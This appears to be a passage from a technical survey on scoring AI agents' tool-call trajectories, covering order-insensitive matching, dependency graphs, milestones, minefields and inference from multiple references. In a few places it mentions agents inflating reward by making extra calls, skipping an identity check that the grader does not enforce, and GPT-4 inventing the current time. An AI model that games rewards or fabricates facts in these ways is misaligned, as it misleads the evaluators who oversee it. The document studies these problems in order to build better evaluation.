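- *Optimal assignment.* Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use ToolRL's reward and matching unchanged. MatchTIR, which *HiDiffTIR* (2026) uses as a baseline, has one version with the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm and another with optimal transport, which replaces the one-to-one pairing with a smoother one.
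- *Greedy by score.* In *MATCH*, each reference call takes the unused call to the same tool that scores highest.
- *Greedy by name.* Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents*, pair calls greedily, one to one, by function name.
- *Best match for each reference call.* Zhan and colleagues pair each reference call with the best call to the same tool, but they don't state that each of the agent's calls can be used only once.

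*Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) also uses ToolRL's formula and its scale from −3 to 3.

The *MATCH* reward gives 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 more for the right parameter names, and another 0.3 if the values are right too. It then averages the scores over the reference calls. Suppose the reference is again Paris and then Rome, and the agent gets the Rome call right but labels the Paris parameter "town" instead of "city". Greedy pairing starts with the Paris reference and matches it to the agent's Rome call, which scores 0.7, because the mislabelled call would score only 0.4. That leaves the mislabelled call for the Rome reference, where it also scores 0.4, so the average is 0.55. The best pairing would give 0.7, and so would greedy pairing if the reference listed Rome first. The reward therefore still depends on the order of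 the reference.

Laskar and colleagues' rule could have a larger effect, because it doesn't say which call to choose when several have the same function name. If the matcher takes them in order, it pairs Paris with Rome and Rome with Paris, and the correct agent earns 0.5 instead of 1. The researchers use the same scoring code for evaluation, so they would also count this answer as wrong there. In one of their three datasets, xLAM, 54.2% of training examples contain parallel calls. The problem could affect only the examples that call the same tool more than once, and the paper doesn't report how many do.

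### Extra calls

Matchers also need a rule for unmatched calls. Liu and colleagues give them neither credit nor a penalty in *MATCH*. Laskar and colleagues deduct 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) argues that rewarding only coverage of the reference encourages the agent to make more calls, since each one is another chance to match. Its reward therefore penalizes the agent for going too far over the reference's number of calls.

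But penalizing extra calls can discourage useful exploration. *HiDiffTIR* combines credit for whole trajectories with credit for individual turns. When the researchers gave more weight to individual turns, the model's tool calls reached higher peak accuracy in training, but its average score on the FTRL test set fell from 39.48 to 34.70. They argue that the score fell because the turn-level signal rewarded only the reference calls and suppressed the trial and error that harder tasks need.

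### What happens in the purchase

An unordered matcher accepts all 120 sequences of the purchase, including the 114 invalid ones. Payment isn't last in 96 of those, and in the other 18 it is last but login isn't first.

One possible defence is that most of these sequences could not succeed, because a real shop would reject the premature actions. If the matcher counts only successful calls, it can rely on the environment to enforce the order.

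The preconditions from the previous section make it possible to test this. If the agent makes each call once, all five succeed in only ten of the 120 sequences. Six are the valid orders, and the other four are:

- L A S P B
- L S A P B
- L B S P A
- L S B P A

In these four, the agent pays for one item, then puts the other in the basket and never pays for it. The defence reduces the false acceptances from 114 to four, provided that the matcher checks whether each call succeeded. LangChain's unordered mode compares only the calls, so it would accept L P A B S, in which the payment fails and the agent never tries again.

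The data that tools return can enforce an order too. In the sequential tasks of He and colleagues, each call needs a value from an earlier result, such as a hotel's identifier. If the matcher requires arguments to match exactly, an agent that skips ahead is unlikely to have the right value.

### Where the defence fails

The four remaining errors occur because payment requires only one item, while the user wants two. The environment checks whether an action can run, but an action can run without achieving the goal.

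The defence also misses some conflicts between actions. If the agent logs out before paying, the payment fails and the matcher can detect the mistake. But if the agent adds the book, empties the basket and then adds the pen, every call succeeds even though the book is gone. An unordered matcher can't distinguish this from emptying the basket first. Checking the final state as well, as *RC-GRPO* does, would reveal the missing book.

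A final-state check doesn't catch violations of ordering rules that the environment doesn't enforce, such as the consent rule in the previous section. Suppose an agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund, but the refund tool needs only an order number. If the agent issues the refund first, both calls succeed, but the money may already have gone to the wrong person. In training, both orders would earn the same reward, so the agent would have no incentive to verify identity first.

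LangChain's documentation suggests unordered mode for checking that an agent looked up company policy at some point before it authorized spending on a pizza party. This mode can confirm that both calls happened, but not that the lookup came first. Elsewhere, LangChain recommends strict mode when a policy lookup must come before an authorization. Strict mode enforces that rule but also fixes the order of all the other calls, so it wrongly rejects valid runs that order them differently, as exact matching does.

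Simulated environments may enforce even less. Zhan and colleagues train agents with a simulator that checks whether each call has the right format, then has a language model write a plausible response. The paper doesn't describe a check on the order of calls. If the language model doesn't keep track of the basket, it could confirm a payment before the agent has added anything.

Some evaluation methods let the designer enforce order only where it matters. Apple's evaluation framework has separate lists for ordered, unordered and forbidden calls. *Synthesize and Reward* checks that the agent completes the required steps in dependency order, but ignores order when it gives credit for choosing the right tools.

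## Comparing a trajectory with a graph of required order

In the purchase example, unordered matching accepts trajectories where payment comes too early, and strict matching rejects valid sequences. A matcher can avoid both errors by enforcing only the seven orderings that the task needs. A tester can write simple requirements like these as ordered groups, but some tasks need a full dependency graph.

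### Ordered groups

Apple's *TrajectoryExpectation*, part of a framework for testing AI features in apps, lets a tester list the calls that must happen in sequence and put an "any order" group at any position. The purchase needs three entries: log in, then a group containing the book, the pen and the address, then pay. This accepts exactly the six valid orders. The tester can also list unordered and forbidden calls separately, and choose whether to allow calls that aren't on any list.

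A second payment is still hard to rule out. The tester can't ban a tool that the agent has to use once, and banning all unlisted calls would also block harmless lookups.

Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator* (2026) reports two results for each trajectory: whether it met every expectation, and what percentage it met.

*AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 571 long smartphone tasks, applies the same idea to *milestones*. A milestone is an event or state that a matcher checks for before the end of the task. Some milestones must occur in sequence, such as checking a schedule and then sending a notification about it. Others form a group that can be completed in any order, such as filtering products by price and by brand.

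A language model, GPT-4o, looks for the milestones in the agent's screenshots, ten steps at a time:

- For an ordered milestone, it reports the step at which the agent completed it. The search for the next milestone starts one step later.
- For a group, it checks all the members together. The search then resumes from the latest step at which the agent completed one of them.
- If it doesn't find an ordered milestone, it keeps looking for the same one in later steps.

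A task counts as a success if the agent reaches every milestone. The benchmark also reports average task progress, the share of milestones reached. Cao and colleagues ran eight agents on 110 of the tasks. The best completed 12.7% of them, with average progress of 50.5%. Another completed none but averaged 29.9% progress, so the progress measure can distinguish between agents with equally poor pass-or-fail scores.

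### Orders that groups can't express

In a sequence of groups, every member of one group comes before every member of the next. Some tasks don't fit this pattern. Suppose an agent has to text a friend from a phone that is in low battery mode with its mobile network off. The task has four subgoals: turn off low battery mode (W), switch on the network (N), find the friend's number (C) and send the message (M). The agent can't switch on the network in low battery mode, so W must come before N. N must come before M, and C can happen at any time before M.

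The three valid orders are C W N M, W C N M and W N C M. The table shows four attempts to describe them with groups, which are written in curly brackets. The last attempt uses Apple's list of calls that may happen at any point.

| Expectation | Valid orders accepted (of 3) | Invalid orders accepted (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| {W, C}, then N, then M | 2 | 0 |
| W, then {N, C}, then M | 2 | 0 |
| {W, N, C}, then M | 3 | 3 |
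| W, then N, then M; C at any point | 3 | 1 |

None of them is exact. The lookup can't share a group with both W and N, because those two have a fixed order. It can't go on the "any point" list either, because it must come before the message. A tester could run the first two expectations and accept a trajectory that passes either one. This works here, but larger tasks may need many such expectations.

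A partial order on four subgoals can take 16 shapes, and groups combined with an "any point" list can express 12 of them. The texting task has one of the four shapes they can't express. Another is a pair of separate two-step chains, such as opening and then editing each of two documents.

The wrong grouping can lower an agent's progress score under the *AndroidLens* procedure. Suppose a designer used the first grouping in the table and an agent followed the valid order W N C M. The group of W and C ends at the third step, so GPT-4o starts looking for N at the fourth, although the agent switched on the network at the second. GPT-4o is instructed to judge only what the screenshots show, so unless a later screenshot shows that the network is on, it keeps looking for N and never gets to M. The agent then gets 50% for progress, although it completed the task.

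This may not happen often. According to Cao and colleagues, unordered milestones usually make up only a small part of a task, and the overall sequence is still fixed.

### Milestones in a dependency graph

A dependency graph can express all of these orders. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) uses one for each of its 1,032 test scenarios, in which an agent operates a simulated phone through 34 tools. The simulator saves a snapshot of the phone's databases and the conversation at every turn, and the matcher compares these snapshots with the graph's milestones. CRAB, a benchmark covered in a later section, also arranges key states in a graph.

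In one scenario, the user wants to send a text while the mobile network is off. The scenario has four milestones:

1. The network setting is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

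The graph has arrows from milestones 1 and 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4, which leaves two valid orders. Milestones 1 and 4 describe states, while 2 and 3 describe actions, so a single graph can combine both kinds of check.

The matcher scores a trajectory in three steps:

1. It compares every milestone with every snapshot and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. The designer chooses how to compare each field, for example an exact match for the network setting and word overlap for the message text. The similarity of a database row is the geometric mean of its fields, so one field with a similarity of 0 makes the whole row 0. If a milestone covers several rows, the matcher finds their best pairing with the rows in the snapshot.
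2. It considers the ways of assigning milestones to snapshots in which each milestone comes after those it depends on.
3. It picks the assignment with the highest average similarity.

For *m* milestones v₁ to vₘ, where f(vᵢ) is the snapshot assigned to milestone vᵢ, the score is

score = max over f of (1/m) · Σ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ)).

Suppose an agent finds the contact and tries to send the message, but gets an error because the network is off. It then turns on the network and tries again. The message goes to the right number, but its text has a similarity of 0.81 to the expected text. The similarity for milestone 4 is the geometric mean of 1 and 0.81, which is 0.9. The table shows all the similarities, assuming that a call appears only in its own snapshot and that its effect appears in the next one.

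| Milestone | Contact search | First attempt to send | Network switched on | Second attempt to send | Message stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Network on | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Contact search | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Call to send | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 4. Message stored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.9** |

The bold entries are the best assignment, with a score of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.975. The first attempt to send matches milestone 3 perfectly, but it comes before the network is on, so the matcher uses the second attempt. The failed attempt does not lower the agent's score. The score would also be 0.975 if the agent had switched on the network before looking up the contact.

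Trying every assignment would be too slow for long trajectories, so a matcher can instead go through the snapshots in order and keep only the best total so far for each set of milestones that the agent could have finished. These sets are the order ideals from the earlier section on commuting. The message graph has six of them, so five snapshots require at most 30 totals.

The simulator also handles calls that are safe in either order but not at the same time. If it detects that parallel calls could interfere with each other, it makes them interfere. In scenarios where one tool depends on a state that another must set, GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100 and Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher, at 82.6 and 84.5. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' tendency to call dependent tools in parallel. All four models date from 2024 or earlier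 and are long out of date.

### What the score leaves out

The graph detects the mistakes in the purchase that unordered matching missed, but the penalty is small. In the order L A S P B, the agent pays for the book and then adds the pen. With one milestone per subgoal, the matcher can give credit for the payment or the pen, but not both, because the pen must come first, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. An agent that did everything except pay would also get 0.8, although it spent no money.

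An agent can get partial credit for a step whose prerequisite it never met. Suppose an agent in the texting scenario finds the contact, tries once to send the message with the network off, and gives up. The published formula can match milestone 1 to any earlier snapshot, with a similarity of 0. The contact search and the failed call still count in full, so the agent scores 0.5 without sending anything.

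The benchmark's headline results are averages of these scores. GPT-4o had the highest average in 2024, 73.0, but this doesn't mean it completed 73% of the scenarios. A designer who needs a pass/fail result instead of a measure of progress has to require every milestone to reach a minimum similarity.

The score also ignores anything the agent does beyond the milestones. For actions that must never happen, Lu and colleagues use *minefields*. The matcher scores these in the same way as milestones and sets the whole trajectory's score to zero if the minefield score is anything above zero:

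final score = milestone score × (1 if the minefield score is 0, otherwise 0).

Minefields mainly test whether an agent recognises that it can't complete a task. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it, so it should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool, which reduced its score to zero.

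A minefield needs exact comparisons because any similarity above zero triggers the penalty. If a minefield forbade a particular message and compared texts by word overlap, a harmless message to the same person could trigger the penalty by sharing a single word. A minefield also can't forbid two events only in combination, because if it lists both, either one alone raises the average above zero.

Two other comparisons help with this by looking at a pair of milestones. One checks whether a database changed between them. In the purchase, it could catch a second payment by checking that the list of orders stays the same between the first payment and the agent's final message. The other checks whether the output of one call appears in a later one, and could confirm that the agent sent the message to the number that the contact search returned.

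A rule that the agent must get consent before charging a card would add another arrow to the graph, but Lu and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't yet cover mandatory confirmation and authentication.

A plan can also respect every dependency and still do the wrong thing. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren et al., 2026) tested planners on four datasets in which a graph shows which tools can follow which. One planner, GNN4Plan, chooses each tool only from those that can legally follow the last one. All of its transitions were legal, but its plans matched the reference in only 6.4% to 37.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and the language model. Exact matching can reject valid alternatives, but reordering probably explains little of the gap, because *GRAFT* used only tasks whose dependencies form a single chain. A matcher therefore has to check both that the agent respected the dependencies and that it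 reached the task's milestones.

### A test on surgical plans

The most direct comparison between similarity to a reference and rules about order comes from surgery. In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied plans for gastric bypass, an operation in which surgeons make a small stomach pouch and connect it to the small intestine. Their dataset has 140 recorded operations, labeled with 11 phases and 45 steps. Two experienced surgeons turned the requirements in the dataset's annotation protocol into explicit rules.

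One phase tests the new connection for leaks. Its four required steps are to place a tube in the stomach, clamp the intestine, inject dye and look for leaks. The rules for each phase have four parts:

- *Required steps*, such as these four.
- *Allowed steps*, which the surgeon may add, such as stopping a bleed or rinsing the area.
- *Dependencies*. The surgeon must clamp the intestine before injecting the dye, because otherwise the dye escapes downstream. The inspection comes after the injection.
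- *Forbidden orderings*. Rinsing may start only after clamping, and none of the test steps may reappear after the last inspection.

These rules can say more than a plain partial order, because they cover optional steps and steps that occur more than once.

The researchers then assembled 191 plans that satisfied the rules and 199 that broke at least one. The invalid plans had ordering errors, content errors (steps that don't belong in the phase), or both. The researchers used three measures to score each plan's similarity to the dataset's standard sequence, and counted a plan as valid if its score reached 0.7. Six language models judged the same plans without a cut-off. The table shows the percentage of plans that each method classified correctly.

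| Method | Valid plans | Order errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 18.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Jaccard overlap | 40.3 | 46.5 | 85.3 |
| Relative order accuracy | 93.2 | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5 | 11.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4 | 18.3 | 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | 80.3 | 97.1 |
| Hulu-Med 32B (a medical model) | 99.0 | 8.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 35.2 | 85.3 |
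| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 38.0 | 91.2 |

Edit distance rejected more than four in five valid plans. Relative order accuracy accepted nearly all of them, but also nearly nine in ten plans with order errors. Over all 390 plans, edit distance was right about 55% of the time and relative order accuracy about 54%, compared with 51% for calling every plan invalid.

The leak test helps explain the pattern. Suppose a plan injects the dye before clamping but otherwise matches the reference. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. This swap takes two edits, so in the measure's simplest form the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and the plan fails. But a harmless swap of two steps also takes two edits. In the purchase, adding the pen before the book gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, which fails, while forgetting the pen takes one deletion and passes with 0.8.

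Relative order accuracy is the fraction of step pairs that are in the same order as in the reference. Four steps form six pairs, and the dye error reverses one, so the plan scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and passes.

A different cut-off wouldn't solve this. With L A B S P as the reference, the valid order L S B A P reverses three of the ten pairs and scores 0.7. The invalid order L A B P S, in which the agent pays before setting the address, reverses only one and scores 0.9, so any threshold on relative order accuracy that accepts the valid order also accepts the invalid one. Edit distance can't separate them either, because both score 0.6. Neither measure distinguishes the seven pairs whose order the task fixes from the three that can occur in either order.

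Most of the language models were good at spotting steps that didn't belong but poor at spotting steps in the wrong order. In one case, ChatGPT approved a plan that injected the dye before clamping because all the required steps were there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most order errors but also rejected 38% of the valid plans. GPT-5.2 had the best overall accuracy, at about 83%.

The judges' instructions probably explain part of this. The judges had descriptions of the steps and lists of the allowed and mandatory ones, but not the ordering rules. They were told to reject a plan for its order only if the order made the phase's goal impossible, and not to reject unusual sequences. A judge following these instructions could reasonably accept a plan that breaks the ordering rules by rinsing the area too early. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

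Li and colleagues withheld the ordering rules because those rules define the right answers, so a matcher that applied them would automatically score 100%. The study shows how badly the other methods reproduce the surgeons' rules, but it doesn't test whether the rules are correct or complete. The researchers kept the rules conservative by leaving out disputed preferences, so a plan that satisfies them meets only a minimum standard of safety. They also constructed the invalid plans systematically, and a different mix of errors would give different percentages.

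### Writing the graph

The main practical objection to this approach is the effort of writing a graph for every task. Lu and colleagues concede that their benchmark is hard to extend because writing milestones and minefields requires deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision. One expert wrote the scenarios, and a second acted as the agent to check that each task was possible and that the milestones suited it. The team then ran at least four rounds of tests with AI agents.

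They saved some work by starting with simple one-call scenarios and extending them, for example by switching off the wifi or leaving out information the agent needs. Scenarios that differ only in how the user phrases the request share the same milestones. Li and colleagues report a similar problem with their surgical rules, which don't readily transfer to other operations or hospitals.

A developer can instead infer a graph from successful trajectories, as the next section describes, or have a language model draft one from the task description. *DYNSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and needs no reference trajectory. It works in four steps:

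1. *Draft.* A language model, Qwen3-Max, receives the user's request, the list of tools and information about the starting state. It aims to write six candidate graphs, and its instructions are to add an arrow only where two steps can't be swapped.
2. *Check.* Ordinary code discards any candidate that names a tool that doesn't exist, contains a loop, or uses a value before an earlier step has produced it.
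3. *Vote.* The system keeps a milestone if it appears in more than half of the remaining candidates, which means at least four out of six. It does the same for arrows.
4. *Simplify.* It removes every arrow that follows from the others.

Voting helps when there are several ways to do something. If half the candidates search for a message by contact and half by date, neither search gets a majority, so the final graph accepts both without requiring either, although it also checks less.

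A majority vote on arrows can create a loop even when no candidate contains one. Suppose three candidates have three steps in the orders a b c, b c a and c a b. Step a comes before b in two of them, b before c in two, and c before a in two. The majority arrows then form a loop, so no order satisfies them all. In the experiments, however, every final graph was free of loops.

Shi and colleagues compared the drafts with the expert graphs from *TOOLSANDBOX*:

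| What they compared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool operations | 84.0% | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| Forbidden events (minefields) | 91.8% | 75.3% | 82.7% |

Precision is the share of drafted items that are also in the expert graphs, recall is the share of expert items that are also in the drafts, and F1 combines the two. The overall similarity between the drafted and expert graphs was 0.789 out of 1, based on how many changes it takes to turn one graph into the other.

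These are good results for graphs that nobody had to write, but the drafts miss about a quarter of the forbidden events, so a matcher using them could pass agents that the experts' minefields would catch. About one in six drafted operations isn't in the expert graphs, and a matcher that requires an unnecessary operation could mark down correct work. The experts may not always be right either, and some of the extra operations may be reasonable.

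The 0.789 covers milestones and arrows together, and the paper doesn't separately report how many of the required orderings the drafts get right. It also doesn't report how often the drafted graphs cause false rejections or false acceptances.

An unnecessary milestone does more damage in *DYNSTEER* than in Lu and colleagues' system. *DYNSTEER* follows an agent as it works and credits only milestones in the frontier, those whose prerequisites the agent has already finished. If each check has a yes-or-no answer and no two milestones compete for the same action, this method finds a complete match whenever one exists, because finishing a milestone early never blocks a later one.

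But suppose the draft wrongly requires the agent to check the network status before sending a message. An agent that switches on the network without checking never completes that milestone, so it can't earn credit for sending the message either. The evaluator may then treat the agent as stuck, since one of its rules ends a run after 16 observations without progress. If the evaluator averaged over the milestones, as Lu and colleagues do, the agent would lose credit only for the one it skipped.

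The system also scores the quality of the work that leads to each milestone, and a low score can keep a milestone from counting. In one example, an agent made four faulty calls before it set a reminder. The original matcher gave it 1.0 because it eventually reached every milestone. *DYNSTEER* gave one stage 0.272, low enough to trigger its rule for ending a run early. The low score may fairly reflect the agent's efficiency, but it penalizes a trajectory that achieved its goal.

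The paper's main result is that the new scores separate models more clearly. On TOOLSANDBOX tasks, a measure of the spread between four models rose from 0.027 to 0.050. A wider spread doesn't mean the scores are more accurate, because a matcher that wrongly penalized one model's typical behavior would widen it too. The two evaluators ranked five of the six pairs of models the same way. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, they ranked four of six the same way.

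## Using several reference trajectories and inferring order from them

Developers often have several successful trajectories for the same task, from different people, different models or repeated runs. They can score an agent against the one that fits best. They can also compare the trajectories to infer which orders the task requires, instead of writing a graph by hand.

### What a single demonstrated action leaves unknown

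As the first section explained, a mismatch with a recorded action doesn't show that the agent's action was wrong. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why offline scores are weak predictors of online success. The offline score *M* is the probability that an agent picks the demonstrated action, averaged over the recorded states. Online success *J* is the probability that it completes the task when it acts for itself. Yang and colleagues prove that

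J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

- *H* is the maximum number of steps.
- *η* (eta) is the average probability that the agent picks a valid action other than the demonstrated one.
- *C* is the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and how often that state occurs in the data. It is 1 if the two always agree.

The proof assumes that an attempt can fail only if at least one action is wrong. On the recorded states, the probability of a wrong action is 1 − M − η. The factor C allows for the agent visiting different states, and H adds up the risk over all the steps.

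An offline test measures M but not η. In the purchase, an agent that picks at random among the valid actions scores about 0.77 offline. Its η is 0.23, so it never makes a mistake and always succeeds. Another agent might pick a wrong action 23% of the time and never choose a valid alternative. It would also score 0.77, but if any mistake ruins the purchase, it would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

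The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With 20 steps, a 5% chance of a wrong action and C at its minimum of 1, the formula guarantees only that the success rate is at least zero. The theorem also assumes that the data contain every state the agent reaches. A single recorded purchase doesn't satisfy this assumption, because an agent that adds the pen first reaches a state missing from the recording.

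Yang and colleagues use a training penalty rather than additional references. The penalty grows as the model moves away from its behaviour before reinforcement learning, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many recent training methods leave it out, but the researchers found, in theory and in experiments, that it makes offline scores better predictors of online success.

The penalty works partly by limiting η. If the original model picks the demonstrated action at least 90% of the time, and the divergence stays below 0.02 in every state, η can be at most 0.1 + √(0.02/2) = 0.2. This limit is weaker when subgoals commute. If the original model has learned from people who use different orders, it might give the book, the pen and the address a probability of one third each after login. For that state, the same formula gives a limit of 0.77.

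The method also reduces the penalty for actions that don't match the demonstration. This protects valid alternatives, but it also reduces the penalty for real mistakes, such as paying straight after login.

### Scoring against the best of several references

A more direct remedy is to verify more actions. Wu and colleagues, whose *LiteGUI* experiment appeared in the first section, attach a set of human-checked actions to a recorded state. The reward is the agent's best match with any of them:

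reward = max over a* in the set of match(a, a*)

The match is a weighted average over action type, click position and typed text. Position or text is left out if the reference action has none.

In the purchase example, the set for the state after login would contain adding the book, adding the pen and setting the address, all of which earn the full reward. If seven of eight sampled candidates are in this set and the eighth is a premature payment that earns zero, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of about +0.4 and the payment about −2.6. With a single reference, GRPO would have given adding the pen, setting the address and paying the same advantage.

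The benefit of using several references depends on how complete the set is. Wu and colleagues describe their set as a finite approximation of the valid actions. Their dataset has about 70,000 recorded states and 11,000 annotations with several solutions, so many states probably still have only one reference.

In another experiment, a strong model also graded the agent's list of subtasks, which provided a second reward. With this reward added, success on OSWorld was 8.13% with single references and 13.24% with sets, about the same gap as without it. Training with single references still left the model below the 11.56% it had reached before this stage, so the second reward didn't make up for the harm from using single references.

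Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right item on a screen, differed by less than one percentage point between single references and sets. This suggests the sets mainly helped the model choose actions rather than carry them out.

Choosing the closest reference also helped in an earlier stage, where a larger "teacher" model guided the small one. The researchers gave the teacher the listed action closest to the small model's own attempt. This raised the teacher's accuracy in choosing between pairs of actions from 46% to 77% on 50 test states. The small model's resulting scores on OSWorld differed too little to mean much: 11.56% when the teacher got the closest action, 11.04% when it got a random action from the set, and 11.11% when it got the whole set.

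### Choosing one route for the whole trajectory

Wu and colleagues can take the best match at each step because each set belongs to a particular state. Doing the same for each position in a finished trajectory would be a mistake. Together, the references L A B S P and L S B A P allow either A or S in the second and fourth positions. A matcher that checked each position separately would therefore pass L A B A P, in which the agent adds the book twice and never sets the address.

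AuditKIT, an open evaluation library, avoids this by choosing one reference for the whole trajectory. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*. A tester can list several valid routes for a task, and the library picks the one whose calls have the highest F1 against the agent's. It breaks ties by recall, then by whether the calls fall into the same turns, then by how much of the route the agent followed in order, and finally by list order. Every reference-based score then uses that route, so an agent can't earn credit for its tools from one route and for its order from another.

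The two purchase routes contain the same calls, so they always tie on F1 and recall, and the library chooses between them by their turns or order. It records which route it chose and how well each one fitted.

Arora and colleagues warn that choosing a route after seeing the trajectory gives an "optimistic measure", and that a good score is not independent evidence of success. In the trajectory L S A P B, for example, the agent pays before adding the pen. The table uses partial credit to illustrate the problem, comparing this trajectory position by position with growing lists of references.

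| References | Best score for L S A P B |
|---|---|
| L A B S P | 20% |
| L A B S P and L S B A P | 40% |
| All six valid orders | 60% |

The trajectory is equally wrong in all three rows, but a longer list of references gives it more chances to resemble a correct one. This also makes scores hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of references. A tester can avoid this by counting only complete matches, but then a correct order that isn't on the list fails.

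### Merging demonstrations into one graph

Two people who start a task differently may reach the same state halfway through, and either could then continue as the other did. A merged graph of the references can represent this, whereas a list treats each reference as a separate path.

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElderBench*, use such graphs to test phone agents on requests from older adults. The benchmark has 249 tasks, of which 119 involve payments, private messages or other conditions that make live testing difficult. For these tasks, the researchers build a graph in four steps:

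1. People complete each task in several valid ways on a real phone, while software records every screenshot, the layout of the screen and the action.
2. The system compares screens by their layout, characteristic text, app and components, and treats matching screens as one node.
3. Each recorded action becomes an arrow from one node to the next.
4. Successful end states become "done" nodes.

During testing, each of the agent's actions must match an arrow leaving the current node. A click can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text only needs to match approximately. The agent succeeds if it reaches a "done" node and declares that it has finished.

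The merged graph can contain paths that nobody demonstrated. Suppose the purchase also has a gift message (G), and two people use the orders L A B S G P and L B A G S P. After three steps, both are logged in with the book and the pen in the basket. If the graph merges these two states, it also accepts L A B G S P and L B A S G P, so the two demonstrations cover four valid orders.

New paths like these are valid if the merged states agree on everything that the goal or a later step depends on. An action that worked for one person will then work for the other, with the same result. But the method can't find every valid order. For example, the references L A B S P and L S B A P share no state between login and the point where only payment is left, so merging them adds no new orders.

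Merging states based on too little information creates wrong paths. Suppose the shop returns to the same home screen after each subgoal and doesn't show what is in the basket. A system that compares only screens would merge every state between login and payment into one node. Adding the book, adding the pen and setting the address would become loops from that node to itself, and payment would lead to the next node. An agent that logged in and immediately pressed "pay" would therefore pass.

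Requiring states to match on too many details keeps them from merging. If a clock or an advertisement makes every screen different, the graph is just a list of separate references.

Agents scored much lower on these graphs than on live apps. Qwen3-VL-Plus had the best live score, completing 76% of the 130 tasks, but it completed only 16% of the graph tasks. UI-Venus-1.5 had the best graph score, 31%, and completed 51% of the live tasks. Zhan and colleagues caution that the two groups contain different tasks and apps, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the graphs. They think the graphs may explain part of the gap, because an agent on a live app can recover by another path, but one on a graph must follow a recorded arrow. Even a harmless scroll fails if no demonstrator scrolled at that point.

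### Keeping only the order that references share

Lists and exact merging accept only what the demonstrations directly support. Inference goes further by asking which orderings hold in all of them.

Treated as a list, the references L A B S P and L S B A P cover two of the six valid orders. Their five subgoals form ten pairs. In both references, L comes before the other four subgoals and P comes after A, B and S, which accounts for seven pairs. The other three pairs (A and B, A and S, B and S) appear in opposite orders in the two references. A matcher that keeps only the seven shared orderings recovers the exact partial order of the purchase, so it accepts all six valid orders.

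If the task's ordering requirements form a partial order and every reference is correct, each requirement holds in every reference. The inferred order therefore includes all the real requirements, and matching against it never accepts an invalid sequence. The inferred order may also include accidental requirements, which cause false rejections. More correct references can remove accidental requirements but never add them.

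A few well-chosen reference trajectories are enough to infer which subgoals must come before others. Li and colleagues cite a classical result that any partial order on four or more items can be recovered from a set of its valid orders, at most half as many as there are items, by keeping only the orderings they all share. If ten subgoals have no ordering requirements, any one order and its reverse show that every pair can be completed in either order.

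References not chosen for this purpose are less efficient. If the second reference were L B A S P, the matcher would wrongly infer that the address must come after both items, and it would accept only the two orders it had already seen. Two references drawn at random from the six valid orders have only a 1 in 6 chance of showing that all three pairs can go in either order. The chance rises to 47% with three references and 84% with five. Real references are likely to do worse, because people and models tend to favor certain orders.

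### When a subgoal has alternative prerequisites

The guarantee fails if the requirements don't form a partial order. Suppose the shop sells the pen only as an extra, either to customers with a book in their basket or to those with a saved address. The pen (B) then needs A or S first, but not both. Four orders are valid:

- L A B S P
- L A S B P
- L S A B P
- L S B A P

Both earlier references are still correct. But B comes before S in one and before A in the other, so neither A nor S seems to be required before B. The inferred order again allows A, B and S in any order, so it wrongly accepts L B A S P and L B S A P, in which the agent adds the pen before A and S.

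| Matcher built from L A B S P and L S B A P | Original purchase: valid orders accepted (of 6) | Pen needs book or address: valid orders accepted (of 4) | Pen needs book or address: invalid orders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of references | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Graph merged by exact state | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared orderings | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Adding more references doesn't correct the mistake, since even all four valid orders have only the original seven orderings in common. A graph that merges references where their states are identical would accept exactly these four orders, because none of them puts adding the pen straight after login.

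Two partial orders would also work, one with A before B and the other with S before B. A matcher would accept a trajectory that fits either one, much as it can accept either kind of bridge in the earlier Minecraft example. The difficulty is noticing that the task needs two. One sign is an order that the inferred rules allow but never occurs in the references. If agents chose at random among the six orders, B would come first a third of the time, and the chance of never seeing this in 20 references would be about 0.03%. A developer who notices that an order is missing can try adding the pen first to see whether the shop allows it.

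### Inferring an order from noisy logs

Keeping only the orderings that all references share is also fragile. If a delayed log entry puts payment before the address in one trajectory, the matcher drops the real requirement that the address come first. A majority vote tolerates such errors, but with an odd number of references, one order of each pair always has a majority, so the vote imposes an order even on pairs whose order doesn't matter.

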